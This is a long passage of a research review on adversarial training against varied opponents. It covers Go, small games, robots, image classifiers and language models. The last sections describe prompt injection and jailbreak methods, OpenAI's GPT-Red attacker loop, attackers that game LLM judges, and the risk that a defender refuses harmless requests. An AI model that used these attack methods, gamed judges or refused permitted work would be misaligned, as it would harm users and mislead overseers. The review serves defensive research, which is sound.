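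MADRID finds weaknesses in TiZero but does not train TiZero on them. Its output is a set of starting situations, and David Wu added attacks to KataGo's training in the same form. A similar search in Go could therefore supply training positions without anyone training an adversary. Some of those positions might never arise in a real game, because an opponent could not steer KataGo into them. A grid built from known features would also miss attacks like the gift attack.

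### Searching on both sides

MADRID holds the football program fixed, whereas Anne and colleagues extended MAP-Elites to the small games in which they evolved both sides in turn. In cat and mouse, each generation of cats faces 50 mice, and the algorithm keeps a separate grid of 20 cells for each mouse. It then selects 50 cats as opponents for the next generation of mice. A run lasts ten generations.

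The selection step determines how varied the next opponents are. In the version that worked best, all the cats in the grids (up to 1,000) play all 50 mice in a tournament. For each cat, the algorithm ranks the mice by how well the cat does against them. It then groups cats with similar rankings and keeps the best cat from each group. Two cats that chase in different ways but struggle against the same mice end up in the same group. The tournament takes up to 50,000 extra matches per generation, so the researchers gave the versions without one the same number of additional matches for their main search.

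Each version was run 20 times. A cat scores above 0.5 if it catches the mouse in time, and faster catches score higher. When opponents were chosen by ranking, for each mouse in the test there was at least one cat in the final set that scored 0.81 or more, though not the same cat for every mouse. When opponents were chosen at random, the figure was 0.48, so some mice escaped every cat. The selection method made little difference for the mice (0.55 versus 0.54). Another version treated each opponent as a separate goal and kept the players that offered the best trade-offs between goals. It reached 0.60 for cats.

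No single cat did well against every mouse, however. Even the most robust one scored only 0.40 against its hardest mouse. The set included a good cat for each mouse, but choosing the right one required knowing which mouse was coming. This is fine for a collection of attackers, because a developer can use all of them. But a Go program has to withstand every attack without knowing which is coming, so it would still need to train against the varied attackers together.

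The networks in these experiments were tiny, and each run took 1.5 million matches that lasted a few seconds of simulated play. The method has not been shown to find varied attacks on a large network that uses search.

### Attacking the network's internal state

All of these methods look for complete attacks or real positions. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to produce a stand-in for an input on which the system would fail, such as a description of that input or an internal state it might cause. Developers then train the system not to fail in that case. Tseng and colleagues credit the idea to the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

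Latent adversarial training is a concrete version for neural networks. It alters the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Split a network into early layers f and later layers g, so that its output for a position x is g(f(x)). If y is the correct answer and L measures the error, training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

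For each position, the algorithm runs the early layers and finds a small change δ to their output that makes the final answer as wrong as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the answer is right despite the change. It can find δ by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. This requires access to the network's weights, which a developer has. It takes only a few extra passes through the network per position, whereas training a Go adversary takes hundreds of GPU-days.

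Tseng and colleagues list relaxed and latent adversarial training as possible ways to train against many more attacks, but they tested neither in Go.

Small changes to activations may not be enough in Go, because the method assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the activations change a little. Suppose the early layers produce nearly the same activations for a safe ring and a ring in danger, because they miscount the second ring's liberties. Training on the safe ring would then teach the later layers to classify all nearby activations as safe, including those for the ring in danger. To learn the difference, the network needs examples of endangered rings labeled with the right answer, which the adversaries are used to find.

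The method might be more useful after the first attacks are known. A developer could take positions with endangered rings and train the network to recognise the danger under many small changes to its activations. The defence would then also cover undiscovered variants of the attack, provided they produce similar activations. Some of the changes would not correspond to any possible board, and learning to resist those could use up capacity that the network needs for ordinary play.

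### Which methods also train the defender?

| Method | What it looks for | Who trains on the results |
|---|---|---|
| New starting points | One attack per run | Nobody, unless a developer adds the attack to the victim's data |
| PSRO, with or without a bonus | Responses to a mixture of opponents | The other side's next player |
| League training | Weaknesses of the main agents and of the pool | The main agents |
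| MAP-Elites | The best solution in each cell | Nobody |
| MADRID | Situations that TiZero handles badly | Nobody |
| Two-sided search by Anne and colleagues | Varied answers to 50 opponents | The other side's next generation, through selection |
| Latent adversarial training | Harmful changes to activations | The network under attack, immediately |

A method that only finds weaknesses can still serve as a test, and keeping some of its results out of training would make the test more informative. If a method trains on every weakness it finds, the developer has no independent check and still needs to test the finished defence against a new adversary.

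### Different but useless attacks

A search that rewards difference may produce attacks that are new but pointless. A Go adversary could earn a bonus by opening in an unusual corner, even if the opening has nothing to do with why the victim loses. Or it could play in a new way and lose every game. The results in smaller games support this worry. Players can lose on purpose to look different, and the sets of opponents with the widest coverage were not always the best.

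An attack only needs to beat the victim, and it can do so while playing badly in general, as the original cyclic adversary does. A developer could therefore count an attack toward diversity only if it wins, say, at least half its games against the current victim when the victim has enough visits for superhuman play. But applying this threshold from the start would bring back path dependence, because most new attacks begin weak. It makes more sense to keep weak attacks during the search, as MAP-Elites does, and apply the threshold when choosing which attacks to train on.

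Irrelevant differences are harder to filter out, because nobody knows in advance which features the victim relies on. One solution is to test new attacks against a victim that has already learned to beat the known ones. Any attack that still wins must differ from them in some way that the defence did not cover. Iterated adversarial training does this, so the attacks from its nine rounds differed in relevant ways, but they lacked breadth because each adversary needed only a small change to its predecessor's attack. Restarting some adversaries from early checkpoints in every round would address that without any measure of difference, and a bonus for different attacks could be added in runs that keep returning to the same one.

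Some useless attacks in the training data may also be tolerable. The victims in the nine rounds played 18 percent of their games against an adversary. If those games were split evenly among 90 attacks, each attack would get 0.2 percent of all games. KataGo learned to stop known attacks when games starting from attack positions made up a few tenths of a percent of its total, although it trained for much longer and the attacks were already under way in those positions. Even if most of the 90 attacks were useless, the victim might still play enough games against the others to learn to stop them. Finding the useless attacks would waste more compute than training on them.

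## Has training against varied opponents worked in other games?

The experiments that compare few opponents with many come from smaller games and simulated robots, where training an adversary may take only hours. In Go, it can take a thousand GPU-days. In most of these experiments, training against more opponents made the agent more robust. But in several, researchers tested the finished agent only against opponents trained to beat other agents. When researchers trained a new adversary against the finished agent, having trained it on varied opponents tended to delay a successful attack but seldom prevented one.

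### One adversary, then another

Experiments with simulated robots showed the limits of adversarial training several years before those with KataGo did. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked robots that had learned two-player contests through self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won a little under half the time. They trained an adversary to play the blocker for 20 million simulation steps, less than 3 percent of the runner's own training. It learned to collapse on the ground in contorted positions and won about 87 percent of contests without touching the runner, which fell over by itself.

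When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time. It could therefore have won easily, but it lost because seeing the adversary's body led its network to choose bad movements. Similarly, the victim of a cyclic attack has an easy remedy and fails to use it.

Gleave and colleagues retrained two versions of the runner, one against only the adversary and the other against either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each contest. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10 percent against both. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each version, and both new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the weakness they exploited was probably there before the retraining. The later Go adversaries showed the same pattern.

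The new adversaries won differently, though. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the retraining had protected the runner against attacks that merely confuse it, and had forced the adversary to make physical contact. That may be right, but the new adversaries may instead have settled on the first attack that won.

However, the runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat an ordinary blocker. The runner that trained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48 to 57 percent.

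### From one opponent to eighty

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) suspected that such defences fail because the victim meets too few kinds of adversary. They tested this in Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with light beams. Obstacles block the beams, and each player sees only the part of the grid around it.

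Some agents learned through ordinary self-play. Others trained against a population of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, which kept learning too. All the opponents had the same kind of network and the same goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. Every agent trained against a population got 25 million timesteps of training, so a larger population meant more opponents but no extra practice. The researchers trained five agents for each setting, then attacked each agent with three new adversaries trained for up to 50 million timesteps. A similar experiment in Go would vary the number of attack variants, but nobody has run it.

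The average adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps to pull ahead of the self-play agents, and almost twice as long to pull ahead of agents that had trained with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, but the time an adversary needed generally rose with the size of the population, and by less at the larger sizes. Adversaries that kept training still eventually beat the population-trained agents on average.

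By one measure, the self-play agents looked better than the population-trained agents. Attacks on them became less effective on average after about 20 million timesteps, so they were holding up better by the end of the full 50 million. Czempin and Gleave think this happened because adversaries trained less stably against the self-play agents. The self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to attack successfully. Training with a population gave more uniform results, which a developer might value, but it did not beat the best self-play runs.

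The extra protection took a great deal of computation. Training an agent and 80 opponents for 25 million timesteps each takes about 2 billion timesteps in total. The adversaries trained for at most 50 million timesteps, or 2.5 percent of that total, compared with up to 60 percent against agents trained by self-play. Attacks on the population-trained agents therefore took longer, but needed a much smaller share of the computation used for the defence. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation can still be worthwhile, for instance if the developer can limit how many games an attacker plays against the agent. They also point out that more self-play does little for an agent that has stopped improving, whereas a developer can use spare computing power to train against a population.

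In a second game, Simple Push, training against two opponents was enough. The game has two landmarks, one real and one a decoy, and only the defender knows which is which. The defender scores by staying close to the real one, and the aggressor has to work out which that is from the defender's movements. Adversaries could not beat self-play agents in the standard version. The researchers then let the players send each other any of 50 tokens that had no effect on the game. An aggressor loses nothing by ignoring the tokens, but an adversary playing as the defender learned to confuse the aggressor with them and scored almost twice as much as an ordinary defender.

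Aggressors that had trained against two opponents resisted this attack about as well as those that had trained against sixteen. A new adversary had to train for at least as many timesteps as the aggressor had before it did better than an ordinary opponent, and after twice as many it did only slightly better. One plausible reason is that two opponents trained from different starting weights will use the tokens differently, so no single interpretation of the tokens works against both. The aggressor then does best to ignore the tokens, which protects it against any future sender. Czempin and Gleave likewise suggest that a little more variety may be enough to neutralise the channel, and add that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation.

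The researchers did not measure how much the opponents in either game differed. A population of 80 that starts from random weights may contain many near-copies, and the researchers ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them differ more.

### Several adversaries in robot control

A weaker kind of test produced more impressive results. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move forward while an adversary interfered with the commands to their joints. The interference could be at most a quarter as strong as the robot's own strongest command. To show why one adversary may not be enough, they describe a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it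 may topple when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, another can exploit that lean, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

In one test, robots from separate training runs faced each other's adversaries. A robot trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained with three adversaries held up against nearly all of them.

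None of the swapped adversaries had trained against the robot they faced. Czempin and Gleave point out that this differs from their own test. A swap only shows whether a robot has overfitted to its own adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in the larger groups may have been weaker, which would make the robots look more robust than they were. They respond that the same robots also performed better under unfamiliar physics. The table gives the average reward on test tasks with altered friction, which no adversary chose. The last column is for robots that trained with random friction and mass but no adversary.

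| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training with three adversaries instead of one raised the reward of three robots by different amounts: 75 percent for Hopper, 7 percent for Half-Cheetah and 2 percent for Ant. The difference for Ant is small enough to be noise.

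More adversaries were not always better. With Hopper, the researchers tried up to eleven, and the test reward peaked at three. They kept the total amount of training constant, so each adversary got less of it as the number grew, and they suspected that the robot was learning to exploit poorly trained opponents. Czempin and Gleave avoided this by giving every opponent a full course of training, which is why their populations required so much compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a few well-trained adversaries and many poorly trained ones.

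Training with random physics gave the best test results for two robots and by far the worst for the third, Half-Cheetah. It had an advantage because the test tasks used the extremes of the friction range used in that training. But a robot trained for average performance over random conditions can do well in some at the expense of others, and Half-Cheetah learned to move well on slippery ground and badly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues chose a different friction range, random physics gave the best results for Half-Cheetah too, so the method depended on a person choosing the right range, while training against adversaries did not.

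### The latest adversary or all of them?

Iterated training can keep old opponents or discard them, and a study of wind farms unexpectedly found that discarding them worked better. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind steers its turbulent wake past the rear one, which can raise their combined output. An adversary falsifies the readings that the controller uses, within set limits such as an error of up to 10 degrees in wind direction.

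The researchers compared three training schedules. In the first, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the second, it trained against all the earlier adversaries and random noise, drawing one at random for each episode. In the third, the controller and adversary learned at the same time. From each schedule, the researchers picked the controller that did best on average against trained adversaries, and tested it against the strongest adversaries from all three. The controller trained only against the latest adversaries produced at least 7.9 percent more power in these tests than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained only on random noise lost 39 percent in its worst case.

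This is not strong evidence against variety. The adversaries in the final test came from the same training runs as the controllers, and the researchers report no new attack on the winner. They had also chosen the winner from a series whose performance rose and fell sharply. In the latest-only schedule, the controller from round six could no longer handle ordinary noise, and the one from round nine could no longer work with accurate sensors. Controllers that trained against all earlier adversaries did best in both conditions for most of the experiment, although after round eight they too lost the ability to use accurate readings. Quick and colleagues stress that results varied a lot between training runs and that a repeat would almost certainly give different results.

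The schedule that kept every adversary may also have divided training among too many opponents, as in Hopper. Each round lasted 250,000 timesteps, so with ten opponents, each would have accounted for only about 25,000.

Later adversaries can also be poor training opponents because they are no stronger than earlier ones. In both schedules that alternated between training the adversary and training the victim, later adversaries did less damage to a fixed expert controller than the first one did. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, describes a general hazard in which an adversary trained only to make its victim fail may stop getting stronger, and the victim then adapts to a weak opponent. This may have happened in the middle rounds of the Go experiment.

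A defence that withstands several kinds of attack at once can soon fail against a new one. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote programs to attack and defend a simulated self-driving car. In each of eight generations, one defence faced five attackers with different specialities, such as false obstacles or conflicting commands. The third defence got the car to its goal against all five, partly by taking over the pedals and steering, but it gave up control whenever it detected another program sending pedal or steering commands. In the next generation, an attacker sent such commands to make it give up control, and the car crashed. The defence did worse in a parallel experiment with a walking humanoid. Under attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, the defended robot finished only 11 of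 90 walks. Each experiment was run only once, with no comparison against a single attacker, so the results cannot show how much the variety contributed. But each new attacker had seen the previous defence, which made the test more realistic than swapping in attackers that had not.

### When the variety is random

An easy way to produce variety is to disturb the agent's training at random. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tested this in Leduc poker against an unusual attacker, which removes one of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses. Such an attacker does the most damage by concentrating on a few decisions. If the victim reaches decision h with probability ρ(h), and losing its best move there lowers its expected result by δ(h), the damage is roughly

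ρ(h) · δ(h)

A random attacker mostly interferes with decisions where this product is small. When both attackers interfered with the same number of decisions, the victim averaged −2.32 per hand against the one that had learned which decisions to target, and −1.03 against the random one. The gap widened in bigger versions of the game. With a neural network as the victim, the learned attacker did 2.2 times as much damage as a random one with six cards, and 4.8 times as much with forty. Four game sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that random disturbance resembles a real attack less as a game grows.

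Kujur then tried two defences based on randomness:

| Training | Average result per hand under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | −2.45 ± 0.60 |
| Moves missing at random | −1.82 ± 0.31 |
| A collection of fixed random patterns of missing moves | −2.64 ± 0.54 |

Removing moves at random seems to have helped a little, but the ranges overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. The collection of patterns did not help. Kujur concludes that a defence should protect the decisions where ρ(h) · δ(h) is large. This is consistent with the wider case for training against adversaries, which find such decisions by themselves.

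Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to Go. Kujur describes the test of the defences only briefly, and does not make clear whether the attacker was retrained against each one. Also, a player whose best move is unavailable will do somewhat worse however well it has trained. KataGo always had the saving move available but failed to choose it, so better training could in principle have eliminated its entire loss.

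### StarCraft and Stratego

AlphaStar trained in a league that included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents, and it beat top human players at StarCraft II. This shows that a program can train against varied opponents and still become very strong. It does not show how much the variety contributed, since AlphaStar also learned from records of human games. Beating people also doesn't guarantee that a program can beat an adversary trained against it. KataGo beat people at Go but lost to such adversaries.

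DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which both sides secretly arrange 40 pieces and then try to capture the opponent's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to approach a Nash equilibrium through self-play, without a population. Plain self-play tends to circle around an equilibrium in a game like this. DeepNash prevents the circling with a reference strategy, in three repeated steps:

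1. Change the rewards so that each player pays for departing from the reference. If π(a) is the probability of a move and π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference, the player loses η · ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) for making it, and gains the corresponding amount when the opponent departs from its own reference. The constant η sets the strength of the pull.
2. Let both players learn in this altered game until they settle. The payments guarantee a single resting point.
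3. Make that resting point the new reference and start again.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The paper's example starts from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9 percent of the time. After one round, one player shows heads 89.6 percent of the time and the other 26.3 percent. Repeating the steps moves the reference strategy towards the equilibrium. The proof covers exact learning in simple games of this kind, while DeepNash approximates the steps with a large neural network.

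On the games site Gravon, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and reached third place. It also won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight existing programs, none of which it had met in training. But those programs had not been trained to beat DeepNash. The closest thing to an attack came from Vincent de Boer, a co-author and three-time Stratego world champion, who looked for weaknesses in successive versions so that the team could correct them. Perolat and colleagues explain that they did not train DeepNash to minimise its exploitability directly, because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable. But an adversary that falls short of a best response could still reveal a weakness, as the Go adversaries did. DeepNash's results show that it is an excellent player, but not whether it is robust to such adversaries.

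Keeping a program's play close to a fixed reference would not obviously have protected KataGo either, because the defended Go programs were not cycling through the same strategies. A program trained this way would still encounter few ring-shaped groups of stones.

### How far does this carry over to Go?

The Laser Tag and Simple Push results deserve the most weight, since those agents faced fresh adversaries and the researchers varied the number of opponents. Czempin and Gleave guess that the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many broad strategies a game has, and only loosely on the number of possible positions. In Go, training against nine cyclic attacks did not protect v9, although a few should be enough under this guess if all cyclic attacks counted as one strategy, as they do for people.

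Variety may also have helped in the small games for a reason that applies less to Go. Laser Tag and Simple Push both hide information, so an agent may need to randomise, and training against a population of opponents pushes it towards a safer mix of strategies. The tokens in Simple Push are more like the problem in Go, since the agent only had to learn to ignore them, which is always safe, and it learned this from two opponents. Rings in Go are much harder, because the victim can't just ignore them and has to judge which ones are in danger.

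The small games are a harsher test in one way, because their agents act on the network's first output without search. These agents are best compared with v9 at very few visits, where v9 was weakest. But the small games are also more lenient, because their adversaries started from random weights, whereas Tseng and colleagues could start theirs from existing ones.

Adversarial training need not greatly weaken ordinary play. The humanoid runner lost nine percentage points against a normal blocker when half its practice was against the adversary, and v9's loss was also modest. Both kept normal opponents in their training. The losses were severe for the runner trained only against the adversary and for the wind-farm controllers, which suggests that a developer can avoid most of the damage by always including ordinary play in training.

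Computation is the harder limit. Training 80 Go adversaries from random weights would take about eight times as much compute as KataGo's training up to 2022. If this helped as much as it did in Laser Tag, an attacker trained from scratch would then need only about twice as much compute to win as it does now.

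## Do image classifiers and language models show the same pattern?

In Go, finding a new attack can take a thousand GPU-days. Against an image classifier, it takes only a few passes through the network, so developers can train on millions of new attacks. They have still only partly succeeded in making their training sets varied, which suggests that compute is not the only obstacle.

An attack on an image classifier is a small change to a picture, called a perturbation, that makes the network misidentify an object that a person would still recognise. Adversarial training computes a new perturbation for each training picture against the current version of the network, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway.

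Researchers sort attacks on images by how the attacker may change the picture. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but each only slightly. An ℓ1 attack has a limit on the sum of all changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 attack falls between these two, with a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. Other attacks rotate the picture, distort its shapes or shift its colours.

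### One type of change at a time

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified 71.0 percent of test pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attack. When the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each picture, the network's accuracy fell to 16.4 percent. Training on both types raised accuracy against this attacker to 61.1 percent. The best result they could have expected was 66.2 percent, the accuracy of a network trained and tested only on ℓ1 attacks.

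They also proved that some types of attack can be impossible to resist together. In their example, a classifier must predict whether a label y is +1 or −1. Its input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and a large number d of weak features, each with mean y · η, where η is proportional to 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 2η can reverse all the weak features but barely moves the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that relies on either kind of feature is therefore vulnerable to one of the attackers, and no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two.

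The rules of Go create no such conflict, and even for images the proof covers only a simple artificial problem. On CIFAR-10, the conflict lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

Training on two types of attack did not protect against a blend of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, and it classified 65.7 percent of pictures correctly when the attacker could use only one type on each picture. Combining a weaker version of each lowered that to 56.0 percent. Blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 percent.

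A weak attacker can also make a defence look strong, as it did in some of the nine Go rounds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained on three types of attack seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that follow the gradient of the error, because it had learned to make the gradient useless. Its accuracy was only 52 percent under attacks that don't need the gradient.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) built a stronger attacker for training. It constructs each perturbation in small steps, trying an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move at every step and keeping whichever raises the network's error most. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 47.0 percent of pictures correctly under the worst of the three perturbation types, compared with 27.5 percent for the best network trained on a single type. It was less accurate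 than that single-type network on unaltered pictures, at 81.1 percent compared with 90.2 percent.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has improved these figures, but the pattern remains. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuned it on one new attack type after another. The table gives its percentage accuracy after each stage. In the last column, the attacker picks the most harmful of the four types for each picture.

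| Latest training | ℓ2 | Distortion | ℓ∞ | Colour shift | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Distortion | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Colour shift | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

The network became resistant to distortion, then lost almost all of that resistance. The Go victims kept beating their old adversaries, but their training data still included games against those adversaries. When Dai and colleagues kept the old attacks in training and used the most harmful one for each picture, the final score in the last column rose from 2.5 to 36.0 percent. Training on all four types from the start gave 37.4 percent and took about seven times as long as training on ℓ2 alone.

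They also found a way to improve resistance to unfamiliar types without training on them. Let h(x) be the network's raw output for a picture x, before conversion into probabilities. The method adds a penalty to the training error, equal to the average over the training pictures of

max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, over all allowed perturbations x′ of x

This is the furthest that an attack can push the output. Dai and colleagues proved that, apart from a term for sampling error, the gap between a network's average losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's outputs. The penalty raised the score of the network trained only on ℓ2 attacks from 1.2 to 31.3 percent under the worst of the four types. In a harder test with twelve types and a weaker penalty, the score rose only from 0.1 to 5.9 percent.

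The penalty works because a small perturbation never changes the right answer, so a network can learn to ignore it. Ignoring small changes would be dangerous in Go, where one extra stone can decide whether a ring is safe. This difference may also explain why adversarial training generalises better within one type of image attack than among cyclic attacks, though image classifiers have the added advantage of training on new attacks at every step.

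Protection against several types of attack at once is still limited. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranked 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against 180 attacks, and none did better than random guessing under the worst attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a system that routes each picture among several specialised networks. It scored three to four percentage points higher than Maini and colleagues' 2019 method. Under the worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, it classified 18.2 percent of pictures correctly on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, compared with 15.2 percent for the older method. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, the scores were 39.7 and 35.8 percent.

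### A language model that learns to attack

Attacks on language models are pieces of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to help with something it should refuse.

*GPT-Red* describes a program of the same name that OpenAI trained to find such attacks. It started from the language model GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. In each round of training:

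1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, for example to make the defender leak private data. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as those that edit something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. It earns a reward for resisting and finishing the task, and the attacker earns one for achieving its goal.
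5. Both models learn from the result.

This is iterated adversarial training with very short rounds. The researchers compared it with training a defender against each of two attackers that never learned, one of which could still test and revise its drafts. In tests on direct prompt injections that were not used in training, defenders that had faced the learning attacker improved faster and ended up the most robust. However, most of the test attacks came from other attackers that OpenAI had trained in similar ways, so the tests may favour defenders that trained against a learning attacker.

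Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating nearly every version of the defender. The Go adversaries showed the same tendency. When only the attacker learned, it specialised in the defender it was training against and did worse against others.

### Keeping the attacks varied

OpenAI's researchers trained the attacker against many defenders at once to stop it from settling on a narrow class of attacks. They chose defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single attack would work on all of them. To check the result, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

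An attack can also fail to transfer because it is fragile. The paper supports the idea that training against several defenders makes an attacker more varied. It does not measure how much that variety helps the defence, because it does not compare defenders trained against these attackers with defenders trained against attackers that faced only one defender.

The method could be tried in Go, where each adversary in the nine rounds trained against one victim at a time, but the victims would need different weaknesses. The adversary a9 beat both v9 and KataGo's December 2023 network with the same attack, so an attacker trained against those two could beat them without learning another.

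The attacks also vary by task. OpenAI converted much of its ordinary training material into attack scenarios, including web searches, calendars, computer code and screenshots. A defence that works only in emails would fail in many of these.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan presents in the same thesis as the football search MADRID, gets variety from a grid instead of from several defenders. It applies quality-diversity search to prompts, and each cell of the grid pairs a kind of harmful request with a style of attack. A language model rewrites stored prompts to fit other cells, and a judging model selects which prompt each cell keeps.

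Developers can use the prompts in the finished grid to fine-tune the model to respond to them safely. Samvelyan reports that Rainbow Teaming helped make Meta's Llama 3 models safer. This is evidence that the method is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety. The grid also might have no cell for a language model's equivalent of the gift attack.

### Tests on attacks left out of training

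OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. It ranked the attacks by how often they worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one set of tasks from each area, and all coding tasks, for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89 percent. These results are stronger evidence of generalisation than a victim's results against the adversaries it trained against, although the same attacker wrote many of the attacks in both the training and test sets.

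Attacks of a known kind were much easier to stop. In one set of attacks, the injected text imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, resisted 5.2 percent of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. The two models differ in other ways, but a gain this large is hard to explain without the new training. GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack in a collection that people had written for a public competition.

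In the most demanding test, GPT-Red attacked the finished GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from that competition, and could try out and revise its attacks. It succeeded in less than 4 percent of attempts, and succeeded more often against each earlier model. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so part of the drop may come from facing an unfamiliar opponent. In Go, the original cyclic adversary also failed against the May 2023 network until it trained against defended networks. The paper doesn't report an equivalent test, in which GPT-Red would continue training against the finished GPT-5.6.

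### Where language differs from Go

The rules of Go determine who has won. For language models, a program can check some results, such as whether a secret number appears in the answer, but others need a second language model to judge them. Attackers learn to exploit the judging. Some of OpenAI's attackers specialised in harmless requests that a strict automatic check would count as breaking a rule. A defender that trains on many of these may learn to satisfy the check instead of becoming safer. The gift-adversary exploited its scoring in a similar way by dragging games out to the move limit, but in that case the researchers could tell from the rules of Go what had gone wrong.

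Language also allows far more inputs than Go. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^175 possible texts of 35 pieces, compared with roughly 10^172 positions in Go. An attacker can write any of these texts directly, whereas a Go adversary has to reach its position through moves that the victim can answer. No collection of attacks could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

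A defender can partly resist prompt injections without relying on coverage, by learning that instructions in a web page or an email have no authority, however they are worded. This is harder than ignoring the tokens in Simple Push, because the defender still has to use the facts in the page, and attackers disguise their text as coming from someone with authority. No such rule works for jailbreaks, because the request comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help. The defender has to judge each request, much as a Go program has to judge each ring. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so its results are less informative about jailbreaks.

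A language model can also resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, which would make it useless. A Go program can't protect itself this way, because it must keep playing, and a better move improves both its defence and its ordinary play. OpenAI's reward for prompt injections discourages blanket refusal, since the defender has to finish its original task. The researchers report that they also tested for refusals of harmless requests, but they give no figures for GPT-5.6, so it is unknown whether its robustness led it to refuse more of them.
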